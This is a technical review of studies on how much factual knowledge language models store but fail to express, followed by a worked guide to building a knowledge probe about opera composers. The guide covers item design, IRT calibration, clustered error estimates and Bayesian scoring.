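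These percentages are relative differences in W, so a 40% gap does not mean that a model stores 40% more facts than it expresses. For example, a rise in W from 0.60 to 0.84 is a 40% gap, but if we rescale W so that random ranking scores 0, the same two values become 0.20 and 0.68, and the second is more than three times the first. Because the percentage depends on the scale, the figures are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

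In 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. The classifier ranked the added reference answer above every wrong answer in about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions. With 200 wrong answers, a random ranking would do this about once in 200 questions. The 9% fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples may still be possible, since an answer with a 0.1% chance per sample will be missing from 37% of such sets.

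The practical gain was smaller than the gap in W suggests. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised this to 23.7%, although 44.3% of the questions had at least one right answer among the samples. Accuracy was 32.0% when the reference answer was added to the pool. This addition raised Mistral's accuracy by 11.9 points, but Gemma, which had the largest gap in W, gained the least, at 3.9 points.

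### What the classifier may have learned

A classifier trained on labeled answers can pick up signs of correctness that have little to do with the fact itself. To reduce this risk, Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one that the model had also generated. The classifier therefore could not succeed just by recognizing which questions the model found easy. They also removed questions that overlapped with the test. Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance.

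These precautions leave another possible cue. In training, the right answer was always the model's most likely one, while the wrong answer was sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual words more common. The classifier may have learned to distinguish ordinary wording from unusual wording. That would also help on the test, because the reference answers came from a database and the wrong answers from random sampling. In the Volvo question, the right answer also repeats the brand name from the question, which is another cue. Scoring the same answers with the question hidden would show how much such cues contribute, but *Inside-Out* does not include this test.

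*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that the concern is realistic. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli had small models write conclusions to logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format, reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a classifier on hidden states. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it resembles W but pools all the questions. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The short names in *Inside-Out* contain fewer such clues, so the effect there is probably smaller.

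Another test is whether a classifier can predict one model's errors equally well from a different model's hidden states. If it can, it is not using information private to the first model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for a model's own states in the standard comparison. Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so another model's states also reveal which questions are hard. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical reasoning. These classifiers received only the question, whereas those in *Inside-Out* compared answers to the same question, so the result does not transfer directly to *Inside-Out*. It still supports the view that models hold a modest amount of private information about facts.

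Hidden states may also track how strongly a model associates an answer with the question, whether or not the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguished wrong answers based on a strong but misleading association from invented answers with no basis in what the model had learned. The answers based on misleading associations had hidden states much like those of correct answers. A classifier may therefore be good at rejecting random inventions but poor at rejecting popular misconceptions. It could still score well on a large pool of sampled answers, because such a pool contains many inventions.

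### Whether output probabilities contain the same information

The definition in *Inside-Out* requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. The comparison also favored the classifier, which was trained on thousands of labeled answers, while the external scores had no training. A better prompt or a few solved examples might have narrowed the gap.

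In an extreme case, Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time, although half did not. A classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" already gave an AUC of 0.887. This difference was usually smaller for invalid conclusions, but the model favored "yes" so strongly that it was always positive. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four solved examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

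This explains why a model's text can reveal much less than its probabilities, but it does not explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. A constant preference for "yes" raises all the candidates' scores without changing their order, so it does not affect W. The classifier's advantage in AUC over the output scores is more relevant, and it shrank from 0.076 for the smallest model to 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. The task was synthetic logic, and results may differ for obscure facts.

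Other comparisons also depend on how strong the external score is. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a set of output signals. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gains were only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the identifier alone was nearly enough to predict errors.

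*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains, of up to 32 percentage points on ARC and MMLU. It compared hidden states with the probability of each answer's text, which was also a weak score in *Inside-Out*. The paper is now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the earlier gains are poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

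### One phrasing and three small models

W is defined as an average over every way of asking the question, but Gekhman and colleagues used one phrasing because sampling, labeling and scoring 1,000 answers per question was already expensive. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that relying on one phrasing affects results for single facts more than it affects averages. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with the original wording was close to the average over paraphrases. But models answered many more questions correctly in at least one wording than in all of them, and in some cases choosing the best wording for each question would have raised accuracy by 30 percentage points. Some of that increase must be luck, since more attempts give more chances to guess correctly. Still, an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples might appear if the tester reworded the question.

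The computation required also limited *Inside-Out* to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) extends the idea to models of up to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. A linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the models' text answers, especially for less common statistics. This is weaker evidence of stored facts, because a linear model can estimate a region's unemployment from other things the network represents about the region, even if the network never learned the figure.

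### Facts that current models store but cannot recall

Hidden states are not available for most commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore used answers alone to measure knowledge that models hold but do not express. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

In the test for whether a model had stored a fact, the model received the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if most of eight responses were right on at least one of these two tasks. To count as known, a fact had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the article. Two followed the article's order, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the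 Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Between the least-visited and the most-visited pages, the share of facts Gemini 3 Pro had stored rose from 94.5% to 99.5%, while the share of stored facts it could recall rose from 63.3% to 84.6%. Reverse questions were also harder, except when the models could choose from options.

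Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each task, it would appear to store 96% of the facts and know 41%. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. The article's text may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored, although the researchers excluded facts that seemed guessable and did not allow reasoning on the storage tasks.

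Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recall apparently hidden knowledge, but only in the right context. On this view, the model must be prompted better to produce the missing answers in *Inside-Out*, and examining its hidden states is only one way to detect them. Rewording the question alone may not be enough, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in average performance between two phrasings of the same question.

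### Whether reasoning brings the answers out

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. It recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that did not appear to be stored. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps the models recall facts they have already stored. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 11 to 12% of all the facts.

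Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether reasoning produces correct answers that repeated sampling without reasoning would miss. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. The questions came from SimpleQA Verified and from the four relations used in *Inside-Out*. In every case, reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified that share nearly doubled at some sample sizes. Most of these questions ask for a single fact and don't require step-by-step working.

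The extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning gave about 28%. Over many samples, filler helped less than real reasoning, and on SimpleQA Verified its benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

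Recalling related facts also helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning, measured by the share of questions with at least one right answer, and worked better than filler of similar length.

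These results make it plausible that reasoning would recover some of the answers that *Inside-Out* found only with a classifier. Neither study tests this directly, because the models in *Inside-Out* answered without reasoning and *Thinking to Recall* did not use classifiers on hidden states. Researchers could test it on an open model such as Qwen3-32B by finding questions where a classifier ranks the correct answer first but the model never writes it, then asking those questions again with reasoning on.

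Reasoning models do not always make full use of this ability. GPT-OSS-20B already reasons by default, but Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that telling it to think step by step still improved its recall by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions, another trivia-style test. They also found that further training can teach models to reason better about what they remember.

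Reasoning can also mislead a model. *Thinking to Recall* used web searches to check the factual claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash made as it reasoned. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all those claims were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to more false claims and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained in comparisons of different attempts at the same question.

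## Building a probe step by step

Suppose a tester wants to assess Model T, a language model, on its knowledge of who composed lesser-known operas. The tester builds a probe of 100 items, each about one opera. The operas and composers below are real, but all the results are fictional.

### Stating the claim

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) treats a measurement as an argument with four parts. In this probe, the claim is that Model T knows the composers of most operas on a published list of 800. The data are its answers about 100 operas from the list, drawn at random because a tester who picks operas from memory will pick famous ones. The warrant is the assumption that right answers come from knowing the composer, and the backing is the evidence for that assumption. Gathering that evidence is most of the work of building a probe.

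The question format depends on what the tester wants to claim about the model. Open-ended questions measure what Model T can produce for a user, while multiple-choice questions also count names it can pick from a list but cannot produce unaided. This tester wants to measure what the model has stored, so the probe uses both formats.

The tester should also check what 100 items can show. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of items needed is about

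n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from one with 70% takes about 350 items, while 100 items can reliably detect only a gap of about 19 percentage points. Fewer items are enough if both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) can account for this overlap when comparing models. The probe can therefore test the claim about Model T, but it cannot rank models of similar ability.

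### Writing one item

One of the facts is that Antonín Dvořák composed *Rusalka*. The first draft of the stem is "Who composed the opera *Rusalka*?" To find tempting distractors, the tester asks ten other models this question ten times each, without answer options. Of the 100 answers, 58 are Dvořák, 19 Smetana, nine Dargomyzhsky, seven Janáček, four Rimsky-Korsakov and three Foerster.

Dargomyzhsky is also a correct answer, because he wrote a *Rusalka* that premiered in 1856. The tester changes the stem to "Who composed the opera *Rusalka*, first performed in Prague in 1901?" This leaves one right answer, but a model can now use the date to rule out Smetana, who died in 1884. The tester therefore drops Smetana, the most common wrong answer, and uses Janáček, Rimsky-Korsakov and Foerster, who were all alive in 1901.

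Someone who knows opera has to make these checks for every item. A language model can apply the 19 writing rules in BenchMarker and suggest which items to look at first, but it raises many false alarms. Untrained reviewers are not a safe substitute either. Balepur and colleagues avoided crowdworkers because those in an earlier study disagreed with experts on 25% of judgments about question quality.

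The tester then writes two more wordings, such as "*Rusalka* opened in Prague in 1901. Which composer wrote it?" The tester would have to score a reversed question, such as "Which opera by Dvořák opened in 1901?", as a separate item, because models often answer correctly in one direction but not the other.

### Hiding the stem

Before using the items, the tester shows several strong models the options without the questions. The best model picks the key in 41 of the 100 draft items, mostly by choosing the most famous composer. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0.31 to 0.51, so random guessing, which would score about 0.25, is unlikely to explain the result. Peh and colleagues recommend measuring an item's floor this way in advance, using the strongest shortcut rather than the most obvious one.

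The tester removes this cue by arranging the operas in blocks of four that share the same options:

| Opera in the stem | First performance | Key |
|---|---|---|
| *Rusalka* | Prague, 1901 | Dvořák |
| *Jenůfa* | Brno, 1904 | Janáček |
| *Eva* | Prague, 1899 | Foerster |
| *The Tsar's Bride* | Moscow, 1899 | Rimsky-Korsakov |

A model that always picks the most famous name will choose Dvořák four times and be right once. Any other rule that ignores the stem will also average 25% accuracy.

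The blocks do not remove cues in the stem, such as "Moscow" and "Tsar", which both point to the only Russian composer. To find such cues, the tester hides only the title and asks who composed the opera that opened in Moscow in 1899. If models still choose Rimsky-Korsakov, they may know the answer from the date and place, or they may only be matching nationalities. The tester avoids this problem by replacing the opera with *The Dogheads*, which opened in Prague in 1898, and Rimsky-Korsakov with its Czech composer, Karel Kovařovic. If few models choose Kovařovic for any of the other three operas, the block needs a more tempting name.

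### Collecting the answers

The tester gives Model T each of the three wordings five times, four times with the options in rotated orders and once without options. That makes 15 questions per opera, or 1,500 in all, each in a fresh session. The tester records the text of the chosen option as well as its letter, and repeats one order to see how often answers change by chance. When there are no options, the tester asks for a best guess, so that a model does not lose credit by declining when it is unsure. The tester grades these free answers by answer matching and checks a sample of the grades by hand.

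### Calibrating the items

To estimate how hard each item is, the tester needs answers from other models. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the probabilities models gave to every option. They got useful results with only five models, and with about 40 they got results close to those from all 189. But they measured how well the curves predicted new models' answers, which does not show that the estimates for single items were accurate. They also found that curves fitted to right-or-wrong answers were unstable with few models.

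The tester chooses 40 models with a wide range of ability and leaves out Model T and its close relatives. A long list of models may contain many near-copies, which add little information. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel chose their models so that no two had right-or-wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Adding operas would not make up for having too few models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that extra items improve ability estimates but do little for difficulty and discrimination estimates.

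With so few models, the tester fits a simple curve:

P(θ) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Each opera has its own difficulty b, but all share one discrimination a, and the guessing parameter c is fixed at 0.25. With 40 models and 100 operas, this leaves 141 unknowns, compared with 340 if every opera had its own a, b and c. Land and Bikel used similar restrictions in the first stage of their fit.

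The tester also sets priors, using common IRT defaults. Abilities and difficulties get a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and discrimination gets the positive half of the same distribution. If 32 models all answer an item correctly, the prior keeps its estimated difficulty at about −2.5 (with discrimination a = 1) instead of minus infinity.

The tester fits the curve to 32 of the 40 models and holds out the other eight, the same four-to-one split that Dhar and colleagues used. For each held-out model, the tester estimates ability from half of the blocks and predicts the answers in the other half. If these predictions are no better than those based only on the share of the 32 models that got each item right, the ability estimates add nothing useful. The tester then runs a simulation from the fitted curve, as Jiang and colleagues advise, to check how far the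 difficulties can be trusted.

It also helps to keep 20 of the 100 operas unpublished. If a later model does much better on the published 80 than on equally hard unpublished ones, it was probably trained on the questions. With so few operas, only a gap of more than about 22 percentage points would be clear evidence.

### Grouping answers that belong together

Suppose Model T names the right composer in 210 of the 300 answers it gives without options, an accuracy of 70%. If the 300 answers were independent, the standard error would be 2.6 percentage points. But the three wordings ask for the same fact. For groups of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of

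√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of answers in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. If Model T is always right or always wrong on all three wordings, ρ is 1 and the standard error is 4.6 points, the same as for 100 answers. If the answers are unrelated, ρ is 0 and all 300 count. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which adjust for the correlation in the data in this way.

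The easiest method is to average the answers in each group and calculate the standard error from those averages. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how chatbots refer people to professional help, reworded each questionnaire item five times and used this method on prompts about 42 symptoms. The researchers call the method conservative because it assumes perfect correlation within a group, but the method does not need that assumption. If the wordings often disagree, the group averages vary less and the standard error shrinks.

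For the version with options, the tester should group the operas by their 25 blocks, because the four operas in a block share their options. The *evalci* library can estimate the score's uncertainty by drawing whole blocks at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score many times. The testlet model, which *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) describes as a form of multidimensional IRT, is a more elaborate alternative. It would add an ability per block for every language model, which is too many to estimate from 40 language models. In the IRT fit, the tester instead enters each opera once per language model, as the share of that model's answers about the opera that were right, so that 12 answers about *Rusalka* do not count as 12 items.

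Some groups are harder to foresee, such as questions about two operas that might both depend on the same encyclopedia article. The Q3 statistic can reveal such pairs, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found that only about 1% of pairs in HellaSwag exceeded 0.20, a common threshold. With 40 models, however, about one unrelated pair in ten would exceed 0.20 by chance, which is more than 500 of the 4,950 pairs in this probe. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) handles small samples by simulating independent items and setting the threshold at the level that only 5% of simulated pairs exceed. That would still flag about 250 unrelated pairs here, so the tester should read only the most extreme of the flagged pairs.

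### From answers to a probability of knowledge

Bayes' rule converts Model T's answers into a probability that it knows a particular fact:

odds after = odds before × P(answers if it knows) / P(answers if it does not know)

If a model that knows the composer always answers correctly, and one that doesn't guesses at random among four options, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model knows the composer by 1/0.25 = 4. Odds of one to one before the test become four to one, which is a probability of 4/5. The table shows the results under other assumptions about guessing.

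| Model T's answers | Assumption about guessing | Chance of these answers without knowledge | Probability that it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right once | Blind guess | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Right once | Cues raise the guess rate | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Right in four orders | Independent guess each time | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| Right in four orders | Same content chosen each time | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Right in four orders | Half of its guesses follow content, half are independent | 0.127 | 0.89 |

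Rotating the options can rule out a letter preference but not a guess based on content, such as choosing Dvořák because he is the most famous. If half of the guesses on such items are based on content, testing more orders cannot raise the probability that the model knows the answer above 0.89.

Repeating an identical prompt tests only for random variation. Rewording the question tests whether the answer depends on a particular phrase, but a model that guesses the most famous option will give the same answer again. Changing the distractors gives more evidence, provided the new ones are at least as tempting. Asking about *Jenůfa* with the same four options also helps, because a model that ignores the stem will choose Dvořák again and be wrong.

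The result also depends on the starting probability. If the tester expects only a 20% chance that Model T knows the composer of an obscure opera, one right answer raises it only to 50%. The IRT fit can supply a better starting probability. Suppose Model T's ability, estimated from the other operas, is 0.5, and this opera has a difficulty of 1.2 and a discrimination of 1. The curve without its guessing floor then gives a 33% chance that Model T knows the composer, and one right answer raises that to 67%.

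### When the two formats disagree

Asking without options is the most useful extra check, because a lucky guess is much rarer, although a failure there is weaker evidence than a success. Suppose the tester has estimated how often each pair of results occurs with and without knowledge:

| With options, in all four orders | Without options | If it knows | If it does not know | Probability that it knows |
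|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Not always right | Right | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Not always right | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The last column again assumes starting odds of one to one. A right answer without options would alone give 0.96, and a right answer with options raises this only slightly, because a model that guesses Dvořák without seeing any names will probably choose him from a list too. Treating the two successes as independent would overstate the evidence and give 0.99.

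Cues matter most when Model T answers correctly with the options shown but incorrectly without them. If cues raise the guess rate from 0.25 to 0.41, the chance of getting this result when the model doesn't know the answer rises from 0.23 to 0.39, and the probability that it does know falls from 0.54 to 0.41. The result is then weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

The tester can estimate the rates for a model that knows the answers by using famous operas such as *Carmen*, and the rates for a model that doesn't by using operas that premiered after Model T's training data ended. Both estimates are imperfect, since the composer of *Carmen* is easier to recall than that of an obscure opera, and recent composers may be harder to guess.

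The probabilities are rough, so the tester should decide in advance how to treat each combination of results:

| With options | Without options | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every order | Right | It knows the composer and can recall the name | Count as known |
| Right in every order | Wrong | It recognizes the name but cannot recall it, or guesses from content | Ask again with new distractors, and report separately as recognized |
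| Changes with the order | Right | A letter preference, or two defensible options | Check the options, then count as recalled |
| Changes with the order | Wrong | It is guessing, or has narrowed the choice to two | Count as not shown |
| Same wrong option in every order | The same wrong name | A misconception, or a wrong key | Check the key, then count as a false belief |
| Right in one wording only | Right in one wording only | An accident of wording, or unstable recall | Report the share of wordings, without picking the best |
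| Right in every order | No answer | It is cautious, or cannot recall the name | Ask for a best guess before scoring |

In the second row, a right answer with new distractors raises the probability from 0.54 to about 0.82. This assumes that Model T chooses correctly 95% of the time when it knows the answer, and that when it doesn't, its second guess is independent of its first. If it would instead guess the most famous name both times, the probability barely changes.

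### What to report

Another researcher needs enough detail to repeat the probe and to apply different assumptions about guessing. A minimal report includes:

- the claim, the list that the facts came from and how the tester sampled them
- the exact model version, prompts, settings and whether the model could reason first
- accuracy with options and without, each with a standard error based on groups of related answers
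- accuracy with the stem hidden, for the strongest model tried
- the flip rate across orders, and how often answers changed when the order stayed the same
- the number of facts with each combination of results in the decision table
- the guess rates used, and the conclusions under at least one higher rate
- the calibration models, the curve, the priors and the results on held-out models, if the tester used IRT
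- how many items the tester removed or rewrote after seeing results, and why
- the answer to every item, except for those kept private

The answers matter because total scores don't show which items caused a result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses item-level records to check whether a test measures the intended ability or is affected by formatting and contamination. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, from a later edition of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, says that unusual item statistics pointed to genuine errors with up to 84% precision, but that judging what a test measures also takes expertise in the subject.

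### What to drop when the budget is small

If the tester has to drop a step, the IRT calibration should be the first to go. It requires 16,000 answers (40 models, 100 operas and four orders), and the tester can estimate how much Model T knows without it. Without the calibration, however, the tester has no difficulty scale and can't compare models that answered different items. If the tester needs that scale, giving each calibration model one random order per item reduces the number of answers to 4,000.

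The tester can cut the extra wordings next, because they add less evidence than the same number of new facts. Then the tester can reduce the four orders to two, the original and its reverse, and repeat one order on only a sample of the items. Together with one question without options and one with the stem hidden, this leaves four questions per opera, or 400 for Model T instead of 1,500.

The tester should keep the expert review, the stem-hidden run and the answers without options. If even 400 questions are too many, testing 50 operas with all these checks is better than testing 100 with only one multiple-choice question each. The standard error will be about 40% larger, but the tester can measure this error. Without the checks, the tester could not distinguish a guess rate of 0.41 from knowledge.
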